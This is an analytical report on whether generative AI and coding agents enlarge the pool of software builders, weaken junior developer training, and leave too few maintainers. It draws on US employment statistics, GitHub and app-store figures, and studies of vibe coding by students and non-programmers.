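# Generative AI and the supply of software developers: who can build software, who gets trained, and who will maintain it

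## What a software developer is, and how juniors used to become seniors

A software developer is a person employed to design, write and maintain software. Governments count developers as an occupation. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code on request, now writes much of the code that developers once typed by hand. It also lets people with no training in programming make working software. In this report, a builder is anyone who makes working software, whatever their job title or training. Both a developer at a bank and a doctor who makes a rota app for the ward are builders.

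Three claims dominate the argument over what follows from this:

- AI enlarges the supply of people who can build software.
- AI damages the training of new engineers, because it does the work on which they used to learn.
- Too few people will remain who can maintain what AI has built.

Meske, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) had touched on all three issues by mid-2025 in *Vibe Coding as a Reconfiguration of Intent Mediation in Software Development*. They expect wider access to software-making, and they warn of lost technical skill and "black box" codebases. Their conceptual paper argues from the history of programming and earlier literature, and it measures none of these effects.

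Some of the claims could be true and others false. The number of builders could grow while companies kept training beginners as before. Bad training would lead to a shortage of maintainers only if people also kept relying on software with faults that AI could not repair by itself.

### The work besides typing code

To decide what a piece of software should do, somebody has to find out what the users need and settle the cases that nobody mentioned, such as whether a customer may cancel an order that has already left the warehouse. The next step is design, which means dividing the program into parts and choosing where to store each kind of data. Then a developer writes the code, a colleague reads it in code review, and tests check that it behaves as intended. The team then releases the software to users and repairs it as needed. For successful software, repair has no natural end, because laws,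 prices, other programs and the users' wishes keep changing.

*Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Practices* (Acharya, 2025) repeats a breakdown by the practitioner Ado Kukic in which coding is one of six typical steps, and the only one done in the code editor. By this account, research, review and working out requirements take up most of a developer's time. But the number of steps is a poor guide to the hours spent on each, and the split must differ a good deal between a two-person start-up and a bank.

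In the 1980s the engineer Fred Brooks distinguished the essential work of software, which is working out exactly what it must do, from the accidental work of putting that into a form a machine accepts. Alenezi (2026), in *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, applies this distinction to AI, arguing that generating code removes the accidental work of syntax but leaves specification as difficult as before. This is persuasive for decisions that depend on what people want, but less so for testing and repair, since some AI tools now run the tests, look up the error messages and revise the code until the tests pass.

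Purpose distinguishes software developers from other people who build software better than skill does. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011), a survey of research on people who program for their own ends, describes professionals as people paid to ship software and maintain it over time. An end-user programmer writes a program mainly for personal use, such as a teacher's spreadsheet of grades or a photographer's script that applies the same filters to a hundred pictures. The same person can do both kinds of programming. An accountant who tracks a family loan in a spreadsheet at home is an end-user programmer, but is doing something much closer to professional development when making a tax spreadsheet that colleagues share and reuse every year.

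Ko and colleagues treat the difference as a matter of degree. The more uses a program has to serve, the more design and testing it needs, and those uses can multiply without planning. Someone writes a quick tool for themselves, others copy it because it is useful, and a whole office comes to depend on code that nobody tested. Errors could do serious damage long before AI. Ko and colleagues give the example of a Texas oil firm that lost millions of dollars in an acquisition because of an error in a spreadsheet formula.

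A junior is a developer in the first years of paid work, and a senior is one who can design, review and repair systems without supervision. Statistics do not record who can do that, so researchers use age, job title or years of experience instead. These measures do not always agree. A 45-year-old who has changed careers may be a junior, and some firms give developers the title of senior after three years.

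### The older training route

Courses taught people to program. The rest of the trade they mostly learned at work, on tasks that grew.

Suppose an online shop's confirmation emails show foreign customers a price without tax. A senior gives the problem to a new junior because it is small and a mistake would do little harm. The junior finds the code that writes the email, changes two lines, adds a test and submits the change for review. The senior replies that the fix works, but three other places in the program repeat the same calculation, and one of them is used for the company's tax return. The calculation therefore belongs in a single shared function. The junior moves it there and submits again. After some months of such work, the junior gets a whole feature to build, later a part of the system to look after, and eventually begins to review the work of newer juniors.

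The senior in this story knew that the tax return depended on that sum, though nobody had written it down. Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to write down and that people mostly learn by working beside someone who has it. It includes a sense of which changes are risky, and of when to go back and ask whether the customer meant what the request says.

This route from junior to senior is old. In the online discussion *A Historical Perspective on COBOL*, denton-scratch, an anonymous programmer who once worked for the computer maker Burroughs, remembers writing code in pencil on coding sheets, which the team leader had to check before the programmer could type the code in at a terminal. One person's memory is weak evidence of how common the practice was, but code review follows the same order today, with a colleague approving a change before it joins the shared program. Even with these checks,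 the Burroughs team shipped a lot of what the programmer calls "spaghetti code" under commercial pressure.

Juniors earned a wage while getting corrections on code that had real consequences, which no course could offer. Employers got routine work done at a junior's salary and, some years later, a senior who already knew the system, though a trained developer could always leave for a rival. Seniors spent hours reviewing juniors' work but could hand off dull tasks. This arrangement depended on a supply of small jobs that were worth paying a beginner to do. If AI does those jobs in minutes, employers lose their immediate reason to hire beginners, and beginners lose the first step toward becoming seniors, which is why some people claim that AI damages training.

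### Earlier tools for people who do not program

Attempts to make programming easier are as old as the occupation. Meske and colleagues recount that programmers in the 1940s set switches and plugged in cables on machines such as ENIAC. Assembly language replaced the cables with short written codes in the 1950s, and languages such as FORTRAN then let a single statement stand for many machine instructions. These changes mainly helped people who were already programmers.

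The backers of COBOL, a language for business, agreed at a Pentagon meeting in May 1959 that more people should be able to program, and the language that appeared in 1960 used statements close to English. In *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science*, a 1985 assessment, Ben Shneiderman wrote that the designers had apparently expected managers and other non-programmers to be able to read the programs. He objected that the semantics of programming (what the instructions do) is at least as hard as the syntax (how one writes them). COBOL still succeeded, but its users were mostly specialists. Shneiderman credits it with an enormous expansion of business computing and with creating a large community of data-processing programmers. Their retirement now worries the institutions that still run their code.

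Fourth-generation languages followed. In these, a person describes the result they want, such as a list of unpaid invoices by region, and the machine works out the procedure. *Good Vibrations?* (2025), a study of how people build software with AI, describes the promise of the time as "programming without programmers". The consultant James Martin gave his 1982 book a similar title, *Application Development Without Programmers*. He argued in the preface that computers had become cheaper than people and that the number of programmers per computer was shrinking fast, so most future computers "will have to work at least in part without programmers". Simon Willison quotes part of the preface in a blog post named after the book.

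This has held up well as a forecast about computers, since hardly anyone who owns a phone or a laptop employs a programmer to run it. But it implied nothing about the total number of programmers. To use invented numbers, 10,000 computers with ten programmers each would employ 100,000 people, while ten million computers with one programmer for every ten machines would employ a million. The occupation would have grown tenfold even though the number of programmers per computer had fallen a hundredfold.

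*Fourth Generation Languages and End Users*, a study of seven organisations, found that very few end users, the people Martin had in mind, worked directly with the new languages. The managers of the data-processing departments had not even considered end users when they chose a language. The sample is small, but the finding fits what had happened with COBOL, when professionals took up a tool that was supposed to make them unnecessary.

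Spreadsheets were different. Ko and colleagues define a program as a set of specifications that can take varying inputs and that a device can execute, and a column of spreadsheet formulas meets that definition. Millions of office workers wrote such formulas without thinking of themselves as programmers, which makes them hard to count. In 1995 the software economist Barry Boehm predicted 55 million "performers" of end-user programming in the United States by 2005. *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited* went back to the method and found that Boehm's figure was really an estimate of people who use computers in businesses. The revised forecast, for American workplaces in 2012, separates the groups:

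| Group | Forecast for 2012 | For each professional programmer |
|---|---|---|
| People who use a computer at work | 90 million | more than 30 |
| People who use spreadsheets or databases | over 55 million | more than 18 |
| People who would describe themselves as programmers | over 13 million | more than 4 |
| Professional programmers | fewer than 3 million | 1 |

This 55 million matches the earlier figure only by coincidence. It counts a different group, and it includes people who only type figures into a spreadsheet that somebody else designed. The 13 million omits people who write formulas but would never call it programming. The number of end-user programmers was probably somewhere between the two. Even the lower figure, after subtracting the professionals it includes, leaves more than 10 million amateurs, or over three for each professional. A large population of untrained builders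 therefore existed well before AI wrote any code.

Low-code and no-code platforms arrived in the 2000s. Meske and colleagues describe how a user of WordPress or Shopify picks templates, switches modules on and adjusts settings through a graphical dashboard. The platform's makers have already built the logic into these choices, which guides users and limits what they can make. Someone whose shop needed a discount rule that the platform lacked had to find a developer or go without. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026), a guide for doctors who want to make their own tools, presents AI as the next step from these platforms. One large difference is that spreadsheets and low-code platforms each covered a limited range of programs, while a model that writes general-purpose code has no such built-in limit.

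### From code completion to coding agents

These tools are built on large language models (LLMs), systems trained on huge amounts of text, including program code, to predict what comes next. The first widely used product, GitHub Copilot, arrived in 2021 and offered code completion. As a developer typed, it suggested the next lines, up to an entire function, which the developer could accept, change or ignore. It was useful only to people who were already writing a program.

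ChatGPT, released in late 2022, let people ask for a function in a plain-English conversation, get the code with an explanation, and paste it into a program. Acharya cites an estimate that 75 per cent of developers were using some kind of AI coding tool by the end of 2023. People still had to put the pieces of code together, run them and work out why they failed.

A coding agent does that part as well. It takes a task in ordinary language, then writes, runs and edits the code, across as many files as the task requires. *Code for All* (2026) says agents arrived roughly during 2025 and names Devin and Cursor among them. The AI company Anthropic introduced its own agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

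In the same month Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, named the most relaxed way of using such tools "vibe coding". In a post reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), Karpathy described asking for changes aloud, accepting them all unread, and pasting error messages back in without comment. If a bug would not go away, Karpathy asked for random changes until it did. The code grew beyond Karpathy's usual comprehension, but Karpathy considered this acceptable for "throwaway weekend projects".

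People soon began using the term for more careful ways of working too. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 266 publications, uses two definitions. In the broad one, a person describes what they want in natural language and a model writes and revises the code. The strict one adds that the person reads little or none of the code and judges it by how it behaves. The strict sense is Karpathy's, and it is more useful here because the broad one groups developers who check every line with hobbyists who check none. Yet in a reply that Willison (2025) published that March, Karpathy admitted to looking at the code more often than not.

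Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026) nevertheless calls programming "something anyone can do". *Software as Content* (2026) disputes that anyone can, arguing that users must still arrive with an idea of the product to be built, and that many people do not think of their problems as missing software. This objection has some force. In *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026), a woman in Romania who is not a programmer makes an app for managing school trips, entirely in Romanian. She typed no code but did a fair amount of the other work that developers do, drawing up a specification, having the AI build from it, testing the result and getting the faults corrected. The AI made significant mistakes along the way.

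Agents became dependable only towards the end of 2025. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) identifies Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, as the first model whose work in Claude Code was generally right at the first attempt. He counts two more jumps in the year that followed. In February, Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quoted Karpathy as saying that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". *November Inflection* (2026) is by a programmer of almost four decades who stopped writing code by hand at about that time and has shipped plenty since.

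In December 2026 an agent can often finish a task that would take a skilled developer a day or more, planning the work, changing the code, running the tests and fixing what fails. In a video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed, Anthropic says its Mythos model moved the Claude models to a new family of chips, made by AMD, in three days with almost no human help. Such a move used to take dozens of engineers months. It is a much larger job than correcting a wrong tax figure in an email, and no employer would have given it to a junior.

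## Counting the people who build software

Whether the supply of people who build software has grown depends on what one counts. The usual measures are jobs counted by governments, accounts on code-hosting sites, publishers in the app stores, and users of services that turn a description into an app, and their growth rates differ widely. US employment of software developers rose by about a tenth between May 2022 and May 2025. Accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together, more than doubled between early 2023 and July 2026.

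### Occupational statistics

The US government surveys employers to estimate how many people work in each of about 830 occupations. The latest edition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), estimates that 1,687,890 people worked as software developers in May 2025, or about one employee in 92. Web developer Laurie Voss's essay *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* (2026) reports that this is 10 per cent more than the 1.53 million in May 2022. It also reports that a separate category, "computer programmer", shrank by 16 per cent in the last year of that period.

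The developer and programmer categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* describes developers as people who analyse what users need, design the software, plan how its parts will fit together and keep it working. The bureau's *Computer Programmers* describes programmers as people who write, modify and test code. The bureau describes developers as giving their designs to programmers, but notes that some developers write the code themselves. In a modern software team most developers do, so an employer could move a job from one category to the other by changing its description.

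It therefore helps to add the neighbouring categories together. The May 2024 figures for developers and programmers come from *Software Developers salary* and *Computer Programmers*, two websites that republish the bureau's tables. The 2024 figures below for testers and web developers are worked back from the percentage falls Voss gives.

| Occupation | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
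| Software developers | 1,654,440 | 1,687,890 | +2% |
| Computer programmers | 109,870 | 92,230 | −16% |
| Software testers | about 199,700 | 186,740 | −6.5% |
| Web developers | about 78,900 | 70,190 | −11% |
| All four | about 2,042,900 | 2,037,050 | −0.3% |

Over that year the four occupations together did not grow, while total US employment, by Voss's figures, grew by 0.8 per cent. Developers gained about 33,000 jobs and the other three lost about 39,000. These numbers cannot show how many of the 33,000 were new jobs rather than old ones under a new title.

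Voss takes the fall in the number of programmers as a sign that AI is replacing people who write code to someone else's specification. AI may be part of the cause, but the occupation was shrinking long before generative AI. According to Fortune (2025), the United States had more than 300,000 programming jobs in 1980, over 700,000 at the peak in the early 2000s, and about half the peak number by 2025.

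Half of 700,000 is far more than 92,230, probably because Fortune's series comes from the government's other large survey, in which households report what people do for a living. AI Work Index, a website that compiles occupational data, lists 381,000 computer programmers, apparently from the 2025 household survey, which is about four times the employers' figure. Evidently, many people call themselves programmers while their employers report them as something else. The gap between the surveys is about 16 times the one-year fall of 17,640 that Voss reports.

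Three features of the employer survey matter for anyone using it to judge the effect of AI:

- It leaves out the self-employed, and so misses a freelance developer or someone who lives off their own app. Someone with two employers can appear twice.
- It pools six rounds of answers over three years, here from November 2022 to May 2025. Two successive annual estimates share four of their six rounds, so a sudden change takes years to show in full.
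- The newest round dates from May 2025, about half a year before coding agents became dependable. The figures describe a labour market that had mostly met code completion and chatbots.

The bureau's projections, updated in August 2026, start from 1,717,800 developers in 2025. This is slightly above the survey's figure, probably because the projections include some self-employed people. The bureau expects 1,892,600 developers by 2035, a rise of 10 per cent, and cites demand for software in AI, robotics and connected devices. This is less optimistic than an earlier projection, reported by Fortune, of 17 per cent growth from 2023 to 2033. The bureau now expects the occupation to take ten years to grow by as much as it did in the three years to May 2025. It also expects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers together, fewer than a fifth of them from growth and the rest from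 people retiring or changing occupation.

### Accounts on GitHub

GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* reports about 36 million "new developers" in 2025. A heise news report on the same data, *GitHub: "Generative AI is now the standard"*, more carefully calls them users and gives a total of more than 180 million. The total therefore grew by about a quarter in twelve months, or slightly more than one new account every second.

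India supplied 5.2 million of the new GitHub accounts, more than any other country. It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* puts India's share at 14 per cent. GitHub also reports strong growth in Brazil, Indonesia, Japan and Germany. The United States still contributes the most work.

Account growth has since sped up. *不写代码的人，正在涌入GitHub* ("People who don't write code are pouring into GitHub", 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, cites Microsoft, GitHub's owner, as reporting more than 225 million accounts in July 2026. This implies about 4.5 million new accounts a month since September 2025, up from 3 million a month in the year before. GitHub has admitted it cannot fully explain the surge.

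The article compares the 225 million accounts with an estimate by the research firm SlashData that 36.5 million people worldwide write code for a living. That is about six accounts per professional developer, so the article concludes that many account holders must do something else, even if some people have several accounts. This is right, but it was also right before AI agents existed. GitHub already had 100 million accounts in early 2023, nearly three times SlashData's figure, because students, hobbyists and people who signed up once to download a file had been accumulating for fifteen years. The total doesn't shrink when people lose interest, so it will diverge from the number of working developers regardless of changes in technology.

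Not everyone who is active on GitHub makes software. 极客公园 describes a collection of about 370,000 classical Chinese poems, a guide to living longer and wasting less money that gained 27,000 "stars" (bookmarks from other users) in under a month, and a popular library of chatbot prompts that contains almost no code. These projects are useful, but their authors are closer to editors than to developers.

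The count also misses some people who build software. Some companies keep their code on their own servers or with GitHub's competitors. A person who describes an app to an online service and uses the result there may never use GitHub.

Voss emphasizes that 80 per cent of newcomers used GitHub Copilot within a week. This shows that newcomers encounter AI right away, but GitHub promotes Copilot all over its own site, and people who try it once may never finish a program. GitHub itself infers that many of the newcomers are complete beginners, because practice projects that teach people to submit their first change are popular.

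The next edition of the annual report, GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), announces record growth for "every kind of builder" and leads with activity, which is an even worse guide to the number of people. AI agents began over 40 per cent of pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). Commits, which are saved sets of changes, were at more than five times the level of a year earlier. One developer with several agents can now produce as many commits as a whole team used to, so commits could rise fivefold without any new people building software.

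### First-time app publishers

To publish an app in Apple's App Store, someone has to pay a $99 fee, build a program that runs and get it through a review. A publisher has therefore finished a piece of software, which someone who only opens an account may never do. Newcomers could be counted each year as the publishers whose first app came out that year.

Voss uses the number of apps instead. New submissions grew by 24 per cent in 2025 after eight years of decline, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were 80 per cent higher than a year earlier. Voss infers that first-time developers are driving the growth, because it leans towards productivity, utility and lifestyle apps, the kinds people make to solve their own problems.

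The number of new apps is weak evidence of how many people are publishing for the first time. Suppose that 1,000 publishers release one app each in a year, and 200 of them are new. The next year the store receives 1,800 apps, a rise of 80 per cent. If 800 additional newcomers made the extra apps, the number of first-time publishers has gone from 200 to 1,000. If 800 of that year's 1,000 publishers used AI to make a second app, the number is still 200. The shift towards small practical apps makes the first explanation somewhat more likely, but an experienced developer with a free weekend and a coding agent would make the same kind of app. The number of first-time publishers has probably increased, but app counts alone are not enough to work out by how much.

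Even an exact count of new publishers would be a poor count of the people who build software. A company with 100 developers counts as one publisher. Someone who sells the same app in Apple's store and Google's counts as two, unless the counter matches the names. A professional who leaves a job and publishes alone looks like a beginner. The biggest omission is probably software that never reaches a store, such as websites, tools for a single office and a rota app for a hospital ward.

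### Users of app-building services

The companies that sell app-building to the public have the most direct view of untrained builders, and an obvious interest in reporting a lot of them. Voss repeats these claims, mostly from other sites' compilations:

- Vercel, which hosts websites and sells an AI tool for making them, claims that 63 per cent of vibe-coding users are not developers.
- Lovable, whose service builds web apps from a description, claims that 60 per cent of its users are not developers and that users create over 100,000 projects a day.
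- Replit, which lets people write and run programs in a web browser, claims that 50 million people have used its platform.

极客公园 reports a different company figure for Lovable, that 80 per cent of users have no technical background. The two figures are hard to reconcile. Civil engineers and data analysts have a technical background but are not developers, so people without a technical background should be a smaller group than people who are not developers, yet their reported share is larger. Lovable's users may have changed between the two statements, or the company may have asked a different question. In August 2026 investors valued Lovable at $13.3 billion, largely on the idea that people who cannot program are a huge market, so its percentages deserve the same caution as any sales material.

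Estimating how many people who are not developers use these tools also requires the total number of users. Lovable's 100,000 projects a day would make 36.5 million in a year. If each user starts ten projects, that is 3.65 million users, of whom 2.2 million would not be developers under the 60 per cent claim and 2.9 million under the 80 per cent claim. If the typical user starts fifty, because it is easy to abandon one and begin again, the estimates fall to 440,000 and 580,000. The assumed number of projects per user, which is invented here, changes the answer far more than the disputed percentage does.

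Replit's figure of 50 million users has the same weakness as GitHub's total, since it includes everyone who has ever used the platform. Replit was also popular with people learning to program long before it had an AI agent, so some of the 50 million presumably typed their own code. Someone who tries Replit, Lovable and Vercel is counted as a user of each, so adding the three totals would count that person three times.

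### Builders without the job title

Voss attributes the mismatch to the many people who have started making software with AI but kept their old jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still counts a marketing manager who vibe-codes a dashboard to see which advertisements brought in customers as a marketing manager. Voss calls this "a capability spreading through every job title", and describes a collapse in the hiring of young developers alongside it.

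The bureau counted 395,240 marketing managers in May 2025. If one in ten of them built such a dashboard, the country would gain 39,524 builders, more than the 33,450 developers it added in the previous year, but neither occupation's total would change. If 2 per cent of the 153.8 million employees who are not developers built one working tool in a year, that would add about 3.1 million builders, nearly twice the number of developers.

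How a few different people would appear in the four counts:

| Person | US employer survey | GitHub accounts | First-time app publishers | Users of app-building services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing manager who makes a dashboard in Lovable | As a marketing manager | Only if she opens an account | No | Once |
| Bank developer who tries Lovable and Replit | As a developer | Probably | No | Twice |
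| Self-employed person with a first iPhone app | No | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
| Student in India with two GitHub accounts | No | Twice | No | Perhaps |

So builders could multiply while the occupation barely grows. Whether they have is harder to establish, and Voss's evidence has some holes.

The job figures are American, while the GitHub accounts come from all over the world. The owners of the 5.2 million Indian accounts could not have appeared in the American survey, whatever their jobs. Many of them may be students who want to become developers, which would make them candidates for the job title rather than people who have no use for it. The dates do not match well either. Voss compares employment in May 2025 with App Store submissions in early 2026, after agents had improved a great deal. Employers may have increased or reduced their hiring in the meantime.

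A more basic problem is that the marketing manager may not be a new builder. Before AI, she might have made the same dashboard in a spreadsheet, which would already have made her one of the millions of end-user programmers. If she has only changed tools, the number of builders has not risen, but she can now build things that would have been hard to make from a spreadsheet, such as an app that her customers log in to. Voss's figures combine people like her with people who had never made any software, and only the second group adds to the number of builders.

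Still, Voss is very probably right that more people are building software, at least software of some kind. GitHub accounts, app submissions and the app-building companies' business are all rising quickly, and agents have removed the need to learn a programming language. The errors in these counts mostly exaggerate the increase and give little reason to think there was none, but nobody can yet put a reliable number on it.

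A household survey could count the people who build software. It would ask a random sample of adults whether, in the past year, they had made a piece of software that they or someone else used more than once, whether AI wrote the code, and what they would have done without it. Answers to the last question would distinguish people who would otherwise have used something else, such as a spreadsheet, from those who would have had nothing. With 10,000 answers and a true share of 2 per cent, the estimate would normally fall between 1.7 and 2.3 per cent, which is precise enough to detect a doubling from one year to the next.

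## Testing what a beginner can build with AI

An experiment can show how good the new builders' software is and whether training still gives people an advantage, which counts of accounts and apps don't measure. Researchers give people with different amounts of training the same task and AI tool, score the finished products, and measure how well prior skill predicts the score. If AI has removed the entry barrier, beginners should score well, and about as well as experienced people.

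Suppose an accountant and a developer each make a booking page, and a judge marks it against ten requirements. Without AI, the accountant meets one requirement and the developer meets nine. If they meet eight and nine with AI, it has removed most of the barrier. If they meet three and ten, AI has helped both, but training still makes most of the difference. If they meet two each on a harder task, the gap between them has closed only because the task was too hard for both. The researcher therefore needs the beginners' scores as well as the gap, and ideally a comparison group that works without AI.

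When a study has many participants, researchers usually report the correlation between skill and score, written *r*. It is 0 if the two have no straight-line relationship, and 1 if they rise together in a perfect straight line. Its square is the share of the variation in scores that skill accounts for, so if the correlation is 0.4, skill accounts for 16 per cent of the variation.

### Early experiments with developers

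The first experiments tested only people who could already program, and measured how fast they worked. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked developers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers. The group with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8 per cent faster than the group without it. Some developers benefited more than others, in a pattern that gave the researchers hope that such tools could help people move into software careers.

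*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers' ordinary work instead of a set task. Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave randomly chosen developers a code-completion tool. Across the three experiments and 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed about 26 per cent more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 per cent. The journal version adds that less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it.

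Larger gains for less experienced developers suggested a falling barrier because they narrow the gap between beginners and experts. If a beginner's time on a task drops from ten hours to six and an expert's from four to three, the beginner is three hours behind instead of six. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), a report on Copilot, also found a greater benefit for less experienced developers. But it classed developers as less experienced if their recent activity was below the sample median, so a veteran who spends most of the week in meetings would also count. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a trial inside one company, found that developers with AI were about 21 per cent faster. Contrary to the Copilot report, those who spent more hours a day coding seemed to gain more, although the difference was not statistically significant.

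Even a consistent pattern would have been of little use for judging how AI affects people who cannot program, because someone who could never have finished the server has no completion time for AI to shorten. These experiments are also now mainly of historical interest, since the tools have changed a great deal. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) notes that other studies had generally tested nothing more capable than GPT-4, an OpenAI model that was well behind the best models by mid-2025.

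### How much prior skill still predicts

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which 100 university students in Zurich built small web apps by giving instructions to an AI. The students never saw the code, and the website the researchers built blurred the AI's output as it appeared so they couldn't read it.

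The students had to copy one app, add features to another, and copy a third whose labels deliberately gave no clue to its purpose. For each task, they could try out a sample app but got no written description of what it did. The researchers decided against providing one because students would have pasted it straight into the AI. One researcher then scored each feature of the finished apps without knowing who had made them.

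The students also took a 12-question computer science test and a test of general reasoning, and wrote an essay explaining a technical idea to a non-expert. Computer science scores had a correlation of 0.39 with the quality of the apps, and essay scores had a correlation of 0.29. Together they accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation in app quality, with computer science contributing roughly twice as much as writing. When the researchers controlled for general reasoning, the computer science correlation fell to 0.28 but remained statistically significant, while the writing correlation fell to 0.19 and was no longer significant.

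App scores ran from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.45. Based on the published averages and spreads, a student who answered four of the twelve computer science questions correctly would be expected to score about 0.39, and one who answered ten correctly about 0.54. That is a real but modest advantage, and nearly four fifths of the variation in scores was not explained by either test. Even with AI writing all the code, most students did not reproduce the samples well, although some were close when they ran out of time.

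Computer science helped people even though they could not see any code. The researchers suggest that courses teach students to break a problem into parts and describe each part exactly. Independent grades for the quality of the students' instructions correlated with their app scores at 0.48, more strongly than either test did. Experience with chatbots did not have the same benefit, since students who used language models more frequently tended to make worse apps.

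These correlations do not prove that taking a computer science course would make someone better at vibe coding. The sample also contained no complete beginners, since every student had passed an introductory computer science course and had used AI for programming before. Including people with no training would probably have strengthened the link with prior skill. On the other hand, the study used Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and a current agent would make fewer mistakes of its own.

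The Zurich experiment had no comparison group that wrote code by hand, so it cannot show how much the advantage of training has shrunk. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had something close to one in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to make a variant of tic-tac-toe and gave half an agent that edited the code directly. The other half had a chatbot that gave at most five lines of general example code at a time, so they had to write most of the program themselves.

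Among students who used a chatbot, those who had scored higher on a web programming quiz made better games. Among students who used an agent, quiz scores did not predict game quality because nearly everyone did well, as one would expect if a lack of programming knowledge were no longer a barrier. In both groups, quiz scores still predicted how well students understood their finished code.

The two experiments seem to disagree about whether skill matters when AI writes the code, perhaps because their tasks were very different. Balepur and colleagues gave everyone a written list of rules for the tic-tac-toe game, and 25 of the 27 agent users copied from it into their instructions. The Zurich students had to work out the requirements themselves. AI seems to have removed most of the advantage of being able to write code, at least on small tasks, but less of the advantage of being able to say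 exactly what the code should do. A better model is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since the tic-tac-toe agent ran on GPT-4.1, which was if anything weaker than Claude Sonnet 4. Balepur and colleagues could also have missed a small remaining effect of skill, since they had only 27 agent users and an easy task.

### Checking and fixing

No one in either experiment had to rely on the app afterwards. When builders do rely on an app, it matters whether they can find and fix its faults. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who vibe-code, in three equal groups. The non-developers had no formal training or professional experience in programming, the novices had taken courses or done small projects, and the professionals had written or reviewed code for work or research. Respondents rated their agreement with a series of statements from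 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the median answer in each group.

| Statement, paraphrased | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can build software that I could not have built otherwise | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| I let the AI write most or all of the code | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Vibe-coded software is often fragile or full of errors | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| When there is an error, I ask the AI again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
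| I sometimes give up on debugging because I cannot understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The non-developers were about as wary of the code as the professionals, but much more likely to get stuck when it failed. About 45 per cent of professionals said they always check AI-written code before using it. The only people who said they never do were non-developers. Fawzy and colleagues call this partial democratisation, because the ability to make software has spread more widely than the ability to evaluate it.

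These are people's own accounts of their habits, and professionals may exaggerate how careful they are. The group labels are also unstable. Of the 96 people who could be matched to an earlier questionnaire, 25 had put themselves in a different group four weeks before. When the researchers allowed for how much and how long people had been coding, the labels no longer predicted how they checked or repaired code. People who spent more hours writing code themselves checked more often and were less likely to simply ask the AI again. Practice may therefore matter more than job title, but the two are difficult to separate because nearly half of the non-developers never wrote code themselves, while about half of the professionals did so for at least 11 hours a week.

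Asking again can be a reasonable way to fix a fault, because a current agent can often find the cause once someone has described the symptom. But someone has to notice the symptom. *FlowCheck* (2026) had three AI systems, including Lovable and a recent Claude model, each build four apps and then revise them in three further steps. The researchers wrote down beforehand how each app should behave and checked it by hand after every step. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and at least one from every system. Such checking does not require reading code, but it does require a clear idea of how the app should behave and the patience to retest it after every change.

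Public stories about vibe coding are more positive than the survey answers. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of blogs, forums and similar sources, classified 64 per cent of 132 descriptions of the experience as instant success and 11 per cent as breakdown or abandonment. In the survey, the median answer in all three groups was neutral on whether vibe coding often goes smoothly. People are probably more likely to post about an app that worked than about one they gave up on.

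### From an idea to an app in use

The Romanian app for managing school trips shows where a beginner needs help. Its maker, a primary school teacher, was skilled with Microsoft Access databases, but a computer scientist had always made the apps she needed. This time she used Google AI Studio, a website where people describe an app and Google's models build it, and the computer scientist advised her and tested the app with her. They describe the project in *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study*.

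She began by describing the requirements in well over a page. They included the size of a class (10 to 27 pupils), the rule that only pupils in a class could join its trips, and the reports she wanted on unpaid fees. Most of this was knowledge of schools that a developer would have had to ask her for. The computer scientist added four technical points, one of which was that a record must never refer to a missing record in another table. For example, a trip could not belong to a class that did not exist.

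The AI built the app in about seven minutes, and putting it online took three more. Testing took the two of them more than 24 hours, over 200 times as long as the build. They were presumably more thorough than most people would be, because they were testing for a research paper. The computer scientist also built an Access version for comparison, which took about four hours.

Some faults were easy to see. In a table of trip totals, the headings had shifted one column to the left, and a list of pupils with unpaid fees also included those who had paid. Others appeared only when a tester did something wrong on purpose. The calendar button blocked birth dates that were too early, but the app accepted almost any date typed by hand, even one in the future. It also let a tester reschedule a monastery trip to the year 1.

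The testers deliberately left out one rule to see whether the AI would supply it. It did not, and the app accepted the same trip twice for the same class on the same day. The teacher could have found this fault by clicking through the app, but only if she had thought to enter a trip twice. The computer scientist was responsible for judging the database design, and neither of them tested security.

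The teacher asked for an Access database and got a web app that resembled one. Google hosted it with no effort on her part, but she could not download it or install it on her own computer. The developer in *Shift-Up* (2026) met a similar limit with Lovable, which put an app online after a couple of instructions, but hosting it anywhere else would have required changing platform and tools.

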